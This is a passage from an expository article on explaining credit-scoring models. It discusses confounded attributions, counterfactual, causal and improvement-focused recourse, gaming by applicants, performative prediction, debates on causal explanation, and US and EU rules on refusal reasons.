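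Confounding can also mislead when the confounders are among the model's features. In the simulation by Dillon and colleagues, advertising has no effect on renewal, but the company spends more of it on heavy users and on customers with a recent upgrade, who tend to renew. The model attributed to advertising an effect that came from those two features. The article corrects this with double machine learning, which predicts both advertising and renewal from the other features, then checks whether the unexplained part of one correlates with the unexplained part of the other. This method correctly found no evidence that advertising affected renewal. It still estimated a large negative effect for discounts, because nobody had recorded customers' need for the product. To estimate that effect correctly, a company would have to vary its discounts at random or find nearly random variation in its records.

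The attributions were right about one feature, the state of the economy, which was unrelated to the other inputs and to any unmeasured factor. Few features that a company or a borrower can control are this independent. Neither the simulation nor tests like the LendingClub experiment, which measured only the model's predictions, can show how often signs reverse in practice.

### Advice for a refused applicant

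Recourse usually starts from a counterfactual explanation, which gives a small change to the inputs that would reverse a decision. *From What Ifs to Insights* traces the idea to a 2014 method that found which words, if removed from a website, would stop a classifier from labelling it as adult content. It suggests that the most valuable use may now be telling people, such as refused loan applicants, what would have changed the decision.

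A list of attributions is a poor substitute because it may not show whether to raise or lower an input, as Bilodeau and colleagues proved. In *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) also found that the features with the largest attributions were often neither necessary nor sufficient for changing a decision. On two of their datasets, covering income and credit, changing features outside the top three could reverse more decisions than changing any of the top three.

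Suppose the lender in the income-and-record example approves scores of 0 or more, and an applicant has an income of −1 and a record of −1, so her score is −1. A counterfactual explanation that changes only the income field would put the raise she needs at 2. A raise of 1 is actually enough, because her record will improve along with her income. Karimi and colleagues' causal recourse method accounts for this. But both methods look for the easiest way to get approved. If inflating her record by 2 is easier than finding a better job, both will recommend it, which would get her the loan without making her any more likely to repay it.

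### Gaming and improvement

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, define the difference between gaming and improvement by what happens to the outcome. An applicant games the model if she changes its prediction without changing the outcome, and improves if she changes both. For a whole population responding to a scoring rule,

improvement = average outcome after people respond − average outcome before.

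If this is positive, the rule encourages improvement. An earlier paper, *Strategic Classification* (2015), uses "gaming" only for methods that break no rules, which would cover opening dummy card accounts but not reporting a false salary. It also notes that lenders keep their scoring methods secret partly because they fear gaming.

It can be hard to tell which kind of response a rule will encourage. If an employer favors programmers who contribute to open-source projects, applicants will contribute more. They will become more skilled if contributing teaches them something, but not if skilled people simply tend to contribute. Records of past applicants could look the same in both cases.

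Miller and colleagues formalize this by proving that designing a rule that encourages improvement is at least as hard as working out the causal directions between features, which observational data alone generally can't settle. Their proof supposes a procedure that, given data and the cost of each action, always finds such a rule or reports that none exists. It applies the procedure to two features that are causally linked in an unknown direction, treating the second as the outcome and letting people change only the first. If the procedure finds a rule, the first feature causes the second, and if it reports that none exists, the second causes the first. Repeating this for every linked pair gives all the causal directions. The proof assumes that changing a cause can always improve its effect on average, which holds for a broad class of models.

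Dropping every non-causal input from the score isn't a reliable shortcut. Another example in the same paper uses the equations of the income-and-record case with a score based only on the record, and whether people improve depends on how hard each of their options is. If raising income and record together is easier than raising the record alone, perhaps because the same adviser helps with both, people will raise both and become better able to repay.

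### Advice that aims at repayment

In 2022, König and colleagues proposed to leave the model as it is and change the advice. Write x for the applicant's current features and a for an action. Their improvement-focused recourse differs from causal recourse only in its target:

causal recourse: the cheapest a with P(model approves | x, do(a)) ≥ target

improvement-focused recourse: the cheapest a with P(good outcome | x, do(a)) ≥ target

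One example is a hospital that uses a model to keep out visitors who probably have Covid. Cough drops might get an infected visitor past the model. Improvement-focused recourse would instead suggest a vaccination, which lowers the risk of infection.

One version of the method tailors its advice to the individual and requires a full causal model, with an equation for every feature and for the outcome. The other requires only the causal graph and the assumption that no hidden variable affects more than one variable in the graph. It estimates the average effect of an action among people who match the applicant on every feature the action does not change.

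An applicant also needs the lender to notice that she has improved. König and colleagues prove that, with a suitable predictor,

P(approval) ≥ (γ − t) / (1 − t),

where γ is the probability of a good outcome after the action and t is the probability the model requires for approval. If γ is 0.95 and t is 0.5, at least 90% of the people who follow the advice will get a yes. For the version based on the graph, the best ordinary predictor is suitable. The individual version needs a special predictor that also looks at the applicant's earlier application.

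They compared the methods on simulated people, whose outcomes they could compute under any action. The table gives results for the individual versions with a target of 95%. Each cell lists the results for ordinary counterfactual explanations, causal recourse and improvement-focused recourse, in that order.

| Setting | Good outcome after acting | Approved by refitted models | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
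| three features, all causes | 41%, 49%, 95% | 60%, 67%, 99% | 3.1, 2.4, 4.1 |
| three features, one an effect | 17%, 23%, 96% | 67%, 73%, 98% | 2.3, 2.2, 3.3 |
| programming skill | 0%, 0%, 98% | 76%, 66%, 98% | 1.3, 0.1, 11.2 |
| Covid screening | 0%, 0%, 95% | 100%, 99%, 95% | 0.6, 0.5, 2.0 |

The original models approved at least 95% of the people who acted, whichever advice they followed. But in the programming and Covid settings, almost nobody who followed the first two kinds of advice improved. For programmers, those methods recommended polishing a profile on GitHub, a site for sharing code, while improvement-focused recourse recommended a degree or more experience. Even where every feature was a cause of the outcome, causal recourse helped only about half the people, because it stops once the model's predicted probability of success reaches 50%.

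The results are more mixed for refitted models, which were new models with similar accuracy trained on the same data. They often rejected people who had followed the first two kinds of advice, but in the Covid setting they approved almost all of them. The effort estimates depend on weights the researchers chose, which count an additional unit of education as 50,000 times as much effort as an additional change to a program on GitHub. The researchers also gave every method correct causal knowledge, so the experiments can't show how well improvement-focused recourse works when the causal graph is wrong.

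### When using a model changes its data

The refitted models in those tests did not learn from the people who had acted on the advice, as a lender's next model would. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, survey research on predictions that influence what they predict. If a video site predicts that a visitor will like a video and displays it prominently, the visitor is more likely to watch it. A forecast of light traffic can turn out wrong because it attracts drivers to the road. A forecast changes nothing if nobody acts on it, so *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) is too broad in claiming that predictions have such effects whenever they concern people.

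Suppose a lender charges more interest when it predicts more defaults, and the extra interest makes default likelier:

actual default rate = 10% + ½ × predicted rate.

If the lender predicts 10%, then 15% of borrowers default. It retrains and predicts 15%, and 17.5% default. The prediction eventually settles at 20%, which is also the actual default rate. Juan Perdomo and colleagues, who introduced the theory of performative prediction in 2020, call such a model performatively stable, meaning it is the best model for the data its own use produces. They proved that repeated retraining leads to a single stable model if εβ/γ is less than 1. Here ε measures how strongly the data respond to the model, β how strongly the slope of the loss responds to the data, and γ (unrelated to the γ above) how curved the loss is. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, which is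 ½ in the interest example.

A stable model need not be a good one. If a default counts as 1 and a repayment as 0, the stable prediction of 20% has an average squared error of 0.16. If the lender instead predicted no defaults and charged interest accordingly, 10% of borrowers would default and the squared error would be 0.10. The lender's estimate of the default rate would be wrong, but borrowers' behaviour would be easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call reducing error in this way steering, as opposed to learning. They compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data collected under a stable model give no reason to change it even if a better one exists. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that accurate predictions are always possible, however they influence people, but shows that they are often undesirable. In the lending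 example, correctly predicting 20% leads to twice as many defaults as predicting none.

Retraining can partly repair the damage from inflated credit records. If everyone adds 1, the lender learns to subtract 1, and the squared error returns to 0.50. Anyone who reports an honest record now loses half a point. If half of the applicants add 2 and the rest add nothing, the lender can't tell who did what. The best linear score becomes

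⅔I + ⅓(R − 1),

with a squared error of 0.67. The lender has to rely more on income because the record has become less informative.

These examples assume how people respond. According to *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), the main difference between the two lines of research is that studies of gaming usually work out people's responses from what they want, while performative prediction only assumes that the responses change smoothly with the model.

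### Does the advice survive a refit?

In *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) ask when advice still works after many people have followed it and the lender has refitted its model. They call a method performatively valid if the new model approves everyone the old one would have approved, whatever share of the new data comes from people who took the advice.

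One of their examples has the same equations as the income-and-record case. There, if the lender advises refused applicants to inflate their records just enough to pass, the record no longer predicts repayment well. The refitted model relies more on income and rejects everyone with a below-average income who followed the advice. Advising people to earn more doesn't cause this problem. A raise increases I and R equally, so the lender can still work out U + V from the difference between them and would fit the same formula again.

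Advice to change only causes can still fail. In another of their examples, an employer predicts whether programmers are qualified from their degrees and their activity on GitHub. Everyone with a degree is active, and 55% of them are qualified, so the model accepts them all. Among people without a degree, only the qualified ones are active, so the model rejects the inactive ones, who are then advised to get a degree. A degree does help, but these applicants tend to lack autonomy, a hidden trait that also affects whether they are qualified, and only 18% of them become qualified after getting one. If they make up a fifth of the new data, the share of qualified people among active applicants with a degree falls to about 43%. The refitted model then rejects everyone in that group, including those who had their degrees from the start.

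The problem came from using GitHub activity, an effect of being qualified, to decide who needed advice. König and colleagues prove that, without hidden common causes, advice can invalidate itself only if the decision or the advice depends on effects of the outcome, or if people are advised to change those effects. Such dependence is harmless if the hidden influences are drawn afresh before people reapply, as with a patient's mood on a given day, or if the features are as informative about those influences after the action as before, as in the income-and-record case.

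They then ran simulations, including one based on college admissions data. When they refitted the model on data that included people who had taken the advice, acceptance among those people fell by nearly 80% in the college setting for both ordinary counterfactual explanations and causal recourse. For improvement-focused recourse, it didn't fall in any setting, including several that the theorems don't cover. But each setting had just one cause and one effect, and the researchers deliberately made the effect easier to change. The results therefore show what happens when gaming is the easy option, but not how often that is the case for real borrowers.

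### The case for simpler advice

Most refused applicants want the loan, and advice that aims only at approval can take much less effort to follow. A lender could protect them from refits of the model by promising to honour its advice until a certain date. König and colleagues (2022) object that such a promise commits the lender to decisions it knows are wrong. The promise can also hurt the borrower if she gets a loan she can't repay.

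A stronger reason for simple advice is that the causes are often unknown. König and colleagues acknowledge that causal graphs are rarely available and that hidden common causes are hard to test for. If a lender wrongly believes that a degree improves repayment, its improvement-focused advice could lead an applicant to spend years studying for nothing. A counterfactual explanation requires only the model, but it reliably describes only what happens when someone changes the entries on the form. An applicant who reads it as advice about her salary is making her own causal assumptions. Doing so would have led the applicant above to aim for a raise twice as large as she needed.

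Some people want to challenge a decision rather than change their circumstances. If an event refuses someone entry because a model associates her country of origin with higher Covid risk, she needs to know that, even though she can't change where she is from. König and colleagues recommend giving people in her position additional explanations that are true to the model.

The word "gaming" can also be unfair to applicants. Miller and colleagues point out that it often carries a moral judgement, usually from the point of view of whoever runs the system. Suppose an applicant's income and ability to repay are both exactly average, but the credit bureau has put someone else's missed payment on her record, lowering the record's value by 1. Her score is −½, and the lender turns her down. Correcting the mistake would raise her score to 0, as it should have been. By the formal definition, this correction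 is gaming because it doesn't change her ability to repay, and improvement-focused recourse would never include it for the same reason.

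## Does an explanation of a model have to be causal?

Advice has to rest on causes, because people who follow it change something. An explanation that nobody plans to act on may not need to. Some researchers hold that explaining anything, including a model's output, means giving its causes. Others put accurate prediction first and distrust causal stories that nobody has tested on new cases. A third view is that the question has no answer until someone says what needs explaining. A small example shows how much these views differ.

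### A proxy that works everywhere

Suppose half of all applicants are careful with money and half are careless. Of the careful ones, 90% would repay a loan, and of the careless ones, 50%. The lender can't observe carefulness, but its form asks whether applicants paid their last phone bill on time, as 80% of careful people and 20% of careless people did. Among those who paid on time, the share who repay is therefore

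0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%,

and among those who paid late it is 58%. The lender uses 82 and 58 as its scores. These percentages are the same in every city, so the model stays accurate wherever the lender goes, although paying a phone bill has no effect on repaying a loan. The bill is a proxy, a stand-in for something the form doesn't record.

The form also asks whether applicants paid their last rent on time, but the model doesn't use the answer. The percentages for rent are the same as for phone bills, and among equally careful people, paying one on time is unrelated to paying the other on time.

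### The argument that explanations are causal

Philosophers have not always required explanations to be causal. In 1948, Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that explaining an event means deriving it from a general law and the facts of the case, which would make explanation and prediction much the same. *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little* (White and Garcez, 2021) repeats a well-known objection. No man who regularly takes birth control pills becomes pregnant, and John Jones is a man who regularly takes them, so he won't become pregnant. The derivation is valid, but the pills don't explain why he won't become pregnant.

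Causal accounts avoid this problem. White and Garcez adopt the philosopher James Woodward's 2003 account, which bases explanation on what would change under an intervention. Explaining why Y has the value y requires a rule relating changes in X to changes in Y, and the fact that X has the value x. Both must be at least approximately true. The rule must correctly give y when an intervention sets X to x, and a different value of Y for at least one other value of X. The intervention may affect Y only through X.

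By this test, a late phone bill explains a score of 58, because changing the entry to "on time" would raise the score to 82. Paying rent on time doesn't explain the score, even though people who do so have higher scores on average. The phone bill doesn't explain repayment either, since making people pay their phone bills would not make them repay their loans.

Khademi and Honavar (2020) apply this way of thinking to attributions in *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models*. They argue that a satisfactory explanation answers a "why" question, and that "why" questions ask for causes. Attributing a model's output to its inputs therefore means stating the inputs' causal effects on that output. As Janzing and colleagues pointed out, measuring these effects doesn't require a causal theory of the real world.

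A counterfactual explanation identifies inputs whose change would alter the model's output, so it identifies causes, but it can leave others out. The refused applicant with an income of 75 and a balance of 25 would have reached the required score of 225 with either a balance of 30 or an income of 100. A method that reports only the smallest change in dollars would mention her balance and omit her income, though both are causes of the refusal. A dishonest lender could keep race out of its explanations by choosing a measure of distance that treats any change of race as very large. Someone who wants to contest a decision needs to know all its causes, and the nearest counterfactual may omit some of them.

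White and Garcez argue that a counterfactual on its own also lacks the general rule that Woodward's account requires. Their Mr Jones earns $32,000, and his bank tells him that $35,000 would have got him the loan. He can't tell whether a smaller raise would change the model's output at all, or whether $34,000 would be enough if he also enrolled in an MBA. They propose giving people both counterfactuals and an equation that describes the model's behaviour around their case. Their method, CLEAR, does this and reports the equation's error. For one person in census records, changing the marital status to "married" raised a neural network's estimated probability of a high income from 0.26 to 0.57, whereas CLEAR's equation gave 0.61.

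The sentence about $35,000 describes the result of an intervention, but White and Garcez consider such counterfactuals shallow causal explanations at best. An equation would help him predict what the model would do with other inputs, which is a reason to want a more general explanation, whether or not all explanations are causal.

### A proof that causal models are necessary

Karimi (2026) makes a much broader claim in *Position: Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise*. Karimi sorts the field's aims into six questions. Two are about the data (what explains their distribution, and what factors generate them), two are about the model (how it turns inputs into outputs, and how its internal parts work), and two are about a decision (why the model made it, and why it would have differed with other inputs). A structural causal model has an equation for how each variable depends on its causes and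 a probability distribution for outside influences. Karimi gives one theorem that the true structural causal model is sufficient to answer all six questions, and another that it is necessary, because any other such model gets at least one answer wrong.

The second theorem follows almost directly from its definitions and assumptions. Karimi counts an answer as accurate and complete only if it exactly matches the true causal model's answer, and assumes that any two different causal models give different answers to at least one of the six questions. So a wrong model must answer at least one of them wrongly. Karimi defends the theorems as defining an ideal to measure real methods against, much as statisticians compare real classifiers with the best possible one.

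An ideal can be useful in that way, but the theorem doesn't show that each question requires the whole causal model. Suppose that paying phone bills did help people repay loans, perhaps by teaching them discipline. The lender's records and scores could be the same, and so could the effect of editing the form. An account of how the model turns phone bills into scores would be correct whether or not paying the bills helped. Karimi also takes a much weaker position than the paper's title suggests, accepting that correlations may be enough for someone who only wants to detect patterns, biases or anomalies, and that how much causal knowledge an explanation needs depends on its purpose.

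### The argument for putting prediction first

Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, describes two cultures among statisticians. Members of the first, which he put at 98% of the profession, assume that a particular kind of process, such as a linear regression, produced the data, and then interpret the fitted weights. Members of the second treat the process as unknown and judge a model by its accuracy on new cases. Breiman objects that the first culture's conclusions are about the model's mechanism, which may not be nature's. When he simulated data with seven inputs, standard checks didn't reject a linear model until the true relationship was extremely nonlinear. Two statisticians can therefore fit different models to the same data, see both pass the checks, and draw different conclusions about the world.

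Yarkoni and Westfall (2017) argue in *Choosing Prediction Over Explanation in Psychology* that psychologists have the same problem. They consider a study with 50 participants and 20 measures that are unrelated to one another, each with a correlation of 0.1 with the outcome. On average, a regression will seem to account for 45% of the variation in the outcome, but only 2% for new participants. Researchers who try several analyses and report the best one exaggerate the fit even more. *Putting Psychology to the Test* points out that, unlike engineers, whose bridges fall down when they miscalculate, psychologists can misunderstand a standard statistical test for years without any result exposing the mistake.

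If many causal stories fit the same data, and the usual checks rarely rule out the false ones, it makes sense to prefer a test that a story can fail. Yarkoni and Westfall expect that more attention to prediction will eventually produce better explanations too. On their view, the phone bill belongs in the lender's model because it has predicted repayment in one city after another, but the story about carefulness is a guess until someone uses it to make a forecast and checks the result.

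This is a good reason to distrust untested explanations. However, ordinary tests on new cases don't test every part of a causal story. A lender that wrongly believed phone bills caused repayment would still correctly forecast 82% and 58% in the next city. *The Prediction-Explanation Fallacy* (Del Giudice, 2024) warns against using models built for prediction to explain the world without considering what they give up for accuracy. Equally accurate predictive models can also suggest conflicting explanations, so Breiman's complaint applies to the predictive models he favored too. And an input may seem more important than others only because it is measured with less error. A questionnaire about money habits might ask about carefulness directly, but if people fill it in badly, the model will rely on the phone bill instead.

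### How a false model can predict better

Even a researcher who knew the true causes might do better to leave some out. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, shows this by splitting the expected squared error into three parts:

expected error = noise + bias² + estimation variance.

Noise is the error that even a perfect model would make. Bias comes from giving the model the wrong form, and estimation variance comes from fitting it to a limited sample. Someone testing a causal theory mainly wants to avoid bias, while a forecaster wants the smallest total error and may accept some bias to reduce variance.

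Suppose that

outcome = income + 0.1 × X2 + noise,

where X2 is a genuine but weak cause, and income, X2 and the noise each have variance 1. The lender has to estimate both weights from n past loans. If c is the correlation between income and X2, a result that Shmueli quotes implies that leaving X2 out improves predictions on average when, roughly,

1 > 0.1² × n × (1 − c²).

With no correlation, the right-hand side is 0.5 for 50 loans, so the false model predicts better, and 2 for 200 loans, so the true model does. But if the correlation is 0.8, the right-hand side for 200 loans falls to 0.72 and the false model predicts better again, because income already contains most of the information in X2.

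Enough data would remove this conflict, but the two aims can still require different inputs. In online auctions, the number of bidders affects the final price. Shmueli describes a study that left this number out when explaining what causes prices, because it depends on the bidders' choices. A forecast made before an auction starts can't include the number because nobody knows it yet, but a forecast made halfway through can use the number of bidders so far. Shmueli recommends treating explanatory and predictive power as separate qualities and reporting both.

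In this debate, explaining means giving a theory of something in the world, such as why some coins sell for more than others. Khademi and Honavar instead explain a model's output. Someone can therefore have a bad theory of why borrowers repay and still have a good explanation of the lender's scores.

### Four things to explain

Freiesleben (2022), in *What Does Explainable AI Explain?*, a doctoral thesis, argues that researchers should settle what they are explaining before they judge an explanation. It could be the model or the phenomenon the model is about, and in either case the explanation could be associative or causal. For the lender, this gives four sets of answers:

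| What needs explaining | Phone bill: on time / late | Rent: on time / late |
|---|---|---|
| how the input is associated with the score | 82 / 58 | 74 / 66 |
| how setting the input affects the score | 82 / 58 | 70 / 70 |
| how the feature is associated with repayment | 82% / 58% | 82% / 58% |
| how changing the feature affects repayment | 70% / 70% | 70% / 70% |

Freiesleben's argument starts from the observation that people who use machine learning turn a practical problem into a prediction problem, which leaves out much of what they care about, and then ask for explanations to fill the gaps. With a model that predicts strokes, for example, a physician who disagrees with a prediction wants to know which features the model relied on. An insurer wants to know whether customers can game the model, a scientist wants to discover new risk factors, and a patient wants to lower her risk. Freiesleben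 assigns these purposes to the four rows, in that order. Even a poor explanation of what someone wants to know is better than a good explanation of something else, which may not answer their question at all.

The division is useful, but it matches purposes to rows too neatly. The first row gives the rent different scores even though the model ignores it, so it could mislead a physician or loan officer who wants to know what the model used. The second row would serve them better. An insurer worried about gaming needs both the second and the fourth rows. If an applicant sets up automatic payments for her phone bill, her score rises from 58 to 82 but she is no more likely to repay, and showing that this is gaming requires both facts. It is therefore safer to state the full task, including what someone will do with the answer, than to choose a row.

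### Which disagreements matter

All sides could accept the numbers in the table. Khademi and Honavar would not call the associations in the first and third rows satisfactory explanations, while Del Giudice uses "explanation" broadly enough to include them. This disagreement is about the word "explanation", and it does no harm if a lender makes clear in its letter which row it is reporting.

Similarly, Pearl (2020), in *Causally Colored Reflections on Leo Breiman's "Statistical Modeling"*, objected that both of Breiman's cultures only describe data, and that neither helps someone planning an intervention. The statistician Ying Nian Wu replied that all models are for prediction, and that a causal model predicts P(y | do(x)). Pearl answered that grouping all models together hides what kind of evidence each one needs. Wu is right that the 70% in the last row is a prediction. But Pearl's point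 matters in practice, because the lender could not learn that figure from phone bills and repayment records alone, however many it collected. It would need an experiment, or assumptions about what causes repayment.

Whether the lender should pay for an experiment depends on its plans. If it only wants to forecast next year's losses, and nothing changes how people pay their phone bills, it doesn't need to know why the proxy works. But if it tries to reduce defaults by giving every borrower free automatic phone payments, the model would give everyone a score of 82, and only 70% would repay. The proxy would stop working once the lender acted on it, even though it had been stable across cities.

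The lender could find this out in advance by giving the service to a randomly chosen half of its new borrowers. If the whole link between phone bills and repayment were causal, 82% of that half would repay, compared with 70% of the others. If carefulness explained the link, 70% of both halves would repay. This would be a test on new cases, as Breiman wanted, and an intervention, as Woodward's account requires.

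## Which explanation method suits which question?

The lender with the phone-bill model had to decide what it was going to do before it could tell whether an experiment was worth paying for. Choosing an explanation method also works best in that order. A lender that starts from a method will get an answer, but perhaps to a question nobody asked. Starting from the claim takes five steps:

1. Write the claim as a sentence that could turn out to be false. "Income matters" is too vague. "With 85 in the income field, the score would have been 210" is specific enough to test.
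2. Decide whether the claim is about the score, the outcome, or the effect of changing something in the real world.
3. Name the population. An attribution needs a comparison group, and a claim about accuracy needs a set of cases with known outcomes.
4. Choose a method that measures the right quantity in that population.
5. Try to prove the claim wrong. Querying the model can refute a claim about the score, and test data can refute a claim about accuracy. A claim about a real change usually needs an experiment.

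The lender has repayment records only for people it approved, all of whom scored at least 225. Any importance measure it calculates from those records describes approved borrowers and can't show whether refusing someone with a score of 200 was a mistake. To find out, the lender would have to approve a few such applicants at random and see whether they repay.

The table applies these steps to five common questions.

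| Question | Method | Assumption it needs | Error from using the wrong method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why this score? | interventional attribution with a stated comparison group | the model behaves sensibly on the artificial applicants the method creates | an observational attribution may blame a field the model ignores |
| Which inputs does accuracy need? | leave-one-out importance for deleting a field, permutation importance for the model as it stands | the test cases resemble future ones | an output attribution may give a large share to an input that only adds error |
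| What will the model do if an input changes? | enter the new value and read the score | the lender won't retrain the model first | an attribution may suggest a rise where the score would fall |
| Will the model hold up elsewhere? | test it on outcomes from other places, then on the first local ones | the new place differs in ways the test places also did | unchanged attributions may hide a large loss of accuracy |
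| What should an applicant do? | improvement-focused recourse | the assumed causes of repayment are right | a counterfactual about the form may recommend gaming, or a bigger raise than she needs |

### One loan file, three readers

The refused applicant scored 200 and wants to know how to reach 225, which her income attribution of +15 doesn't help with. Queries show that an income entry of 100 or a balance of 30 would have been enough, but a real raise of only 10 would be enough if she saved 30% of it and applied once the savings had built up. An honest letter would state that condition and how long the lender expects to keep using the model.

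The model validator, who checks whether the bank's model is fit for use, needs repayment records to measure its error. Suppose the squared error on test loans is 0.080, shuffling income raises it to 0.095, and retraining without income raises it only to 0.081. The current model relies on income, but the bank could predict repayment almost as well without it because balances carry much of the same information. Neither figure would help the applicant, who has to deal with the current model.

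A regulator may want to know whether the refusal letter gives the real reason. An examiner can test this by changing the input named in the letter and running the model again. If the concern is that income acts as a proxy for sex, a zero attribution for the sex field doesn't rule that out, as Frye and colleagues showed with a census model. The examiner would do better to compare men's and women's scores directly, then check whether income predicts repayment equally well for both. Whether income was a reason for this particular refusal also depends on how the law defines a reason.

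### Reasons for a refusal in American law

In the United States, Regulation B entitles refused applicants to the specific reasons for the decision. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, the lender must accurately describe factors it actually scored and include every principal reason. It must name a factor, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to creditworthiness. But it need not explain how or why the factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the residence was too short. The commentary doesn't fix a number of reasons but says that more than four are unlikely to help.

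These requirements are about the score. An observational attribution could lead to a letter that blames the applicant's neighbourhood even if the lender never scored it. The lender doesn't have to show in the letter that a factor causes default, or tell the applicant what to do about it.

The commentary describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons. In both, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with an average and reports the factors on which she falls furthest short. The average is taken over either all applicants or those whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark. If the scoring formula only adds up the points for each factor, each of these differences is an interventional Shapley value, with the chosen group as the comparison population.

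The choice of group can change the letter. Suppose that applicants who only just pass have an average income of 76 and an average balance of 29.8:

| | Points for income | Points for balance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| refused applicant | 75 | 125 | 200 |
| average of those who just pass | 76 | 149 | 225 |
| average of all applicants | 60 | 100 | 160 |

Compared with people who just pass, she is 24 points short on her balance and 1 point short on income, so the letter should give her balance as the main reason. Compared with all applicants, she isn't short on anything, but a program that always reported the lowest difference would name income, because she leads by 15 points there and by 25 on her balance.

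Comparing the applicant with people who just pass is better suited to queries. Raising her balance to their average would bring her score to 224, while raising her income to their average would bring it only to 201. The comparison with all applicants works better when the average applicant passes, because anyone the lender refuses must then be below average on at least one factor.

In a model with interactions, a factor has no fixed number of points, so neither calculation applies directly. Shapley values are a natural substitute. The commentary doesn't mention them, but it allows any method whose results are substantially similar to those of the two it describes.

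The CFPB had also issued guidance on complex models. In a circular on refusal notices, the CFPB (2023) told lenders not to rely on the checklist of reasons in its sample forms if those reasons didn't accurately or specifically identify the real ones. *Withdrawn Guidance* lists this circular and a 2022 one on credit decisions by complex algorithms as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, but the commentary still requires accurate reasons. The National Consumer Law Center, or NCLC (2025), reports that the bureau said it objected to issuing guidance in any form other than a regulation, and that the withdrawal notice didn't criticise any specific interpretation.

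Regulation B has since changed. The law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* describes a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026. None of the three changes it lists concerns refusal notices. One removes the "effects test", under which a seemingly neutral lending practice could be unlawful because it put a protected group at a disadvantage. A federal examiner applying the regulation therefore has one less reason to ask how scores differ between groups, which a refusal letter could never have shown.

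### The European right to an explanation

European law requires more detail about how a company used a person's data. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on the case, C-203/22, on 27 February 2025. According to the CJEU's summary of the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. It could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because it is not a concise and intelligible explanation.

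The Court's standard suggests telling the loan applicant something like "a balance of 30 would have been enough". She could also work that out from the lender's formula, but few people could do the same with a modern credit model. So the standard requires an explanation to be useful to the reader as well as faithful to the model.

The Court also requires that the explanation enable the customer to challenge the decision. For someone with a mistake in her credit record, that means learning that the record lowered her score. If the company considers some of the information a trade secret, it must give that information to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests. A national law can't exclude access as a general rule whenever the information involves trade secrets.

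The judgment interprets the EU's data protection law, but the EU's AI Act contains a separate right. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, people can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and are based on the output of certain systems the Act classifies as high-risk, such as those used for credit scoring. Under paragraph 3, the right applies only to the extent that other EU law doesn't already provide it.

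Górski (2026) concludes in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* that Article 86 doesn't apply to credit scoring for this reason. The EU's 2023 consumer credit directive already entitles consumers to an explanation of an automated creditworthiness assessment, including its logic, its risks and its effect on the decision. Since paragraph 3 applies only "to the extent" that another right exists, Article 86 might still matter for a loan that the directive doesn't cover.

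The consolidated text in Holistic AI's *Article 113* gives 2 August 2026 as the AI Act's general date of application, and Chapter IX, which contains Article 86, has no later date of its own. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that amendments published in July 2026 postponed the rules on classifying high-risk systems and the main requirements for them. Those rules now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses that matter here, which include creditworthiness assessment, according to the law firm Cobalt. Because Article 86 depends on a system being high-risk, it is unclear how much use anyone can make of it before then.

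The amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, exempts operators of high-risk systems already in use by the new date from the Act unless the design of those systems later changes significantly. This exemption does not cover systems intended for public authorities. A private lender that kept its old formula might therefore never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86, though data protection law would still apply.

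Górski objects more broadly that technical explanations don't give consumers what these rights entitle them to. A customer might learn from a letter that being 55 contributed 40% towards her rejection, but she still wouldn't know whether the lender was entitled to count her age. Górski wants lenders to justify the decision by legal and social standards, and interprets the right to an explanation as including this justification. One such standard is the consumer credit directive's requirement that assessments use relevant and accurate information about a person's finances, as far as is necessary and proportionate.

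An attribution can't provide this kind of justification, because defending the use of income requires evidence that income helps predict repayment and a legal basis for using it. But a justification can't replace an accurate account of the model. A lender could persuasively defend refusing people with low balances when its model had refused this applicant for another reason. She needs to know what the model did before she can judge whether the justification applies to her.

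### What bank supervisors look for

Bank supervisors assess the same model by its results. On 17 April 2026, three US banking agencies replaced their 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) recommends outcomes analysis, which compares a model's outputs with what actually happened. It also describes testing the model on cases outside the training sample and from other periods, then continuing to monitor it as clients, products and markets change.

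Explanations play a smaller role. Validators should examine whether a model's design is sound, and the guidance suggests that for some models, "interpretability measures" or comparisons with other models may be more practical than evaluating the model's underlying theory. This is a reasonable use for attributions. If a validator finds that a model gives weight to the last digit of a phone number, she has a reason to investigate even if overall accuracy looks good.

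Neither kind of evidence can replace the other. The income-and-distance model became much less accurate in a new city, yet every letter explaining a score there could still have been correct. A validator could show that the phone-bill model predicts repayment well in every city without knowing what to tell any customer. The guidance also warns that even a sound, accurate model can be risky if someone misapplies it. The phone-bill lender would do this if it put everyone on automatic payments and still trusted the scores.

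The guidance sets no enforceable standards. Banks won't face supervisory criticism just for departing from it, but the agencies can still act against violations of law and unsafe practices that result from poor model management. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and excludes generative and agentic AI. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, one of the three agencies, announced that it was also rescinding its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models. The agencies planned to ask for information on how banks use AI. For now, an American lender must by law tell a refused applicant its reasons, but this guidance leaves the lender considerable freedom in how to show that the model works.

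### When explanation methods disagree

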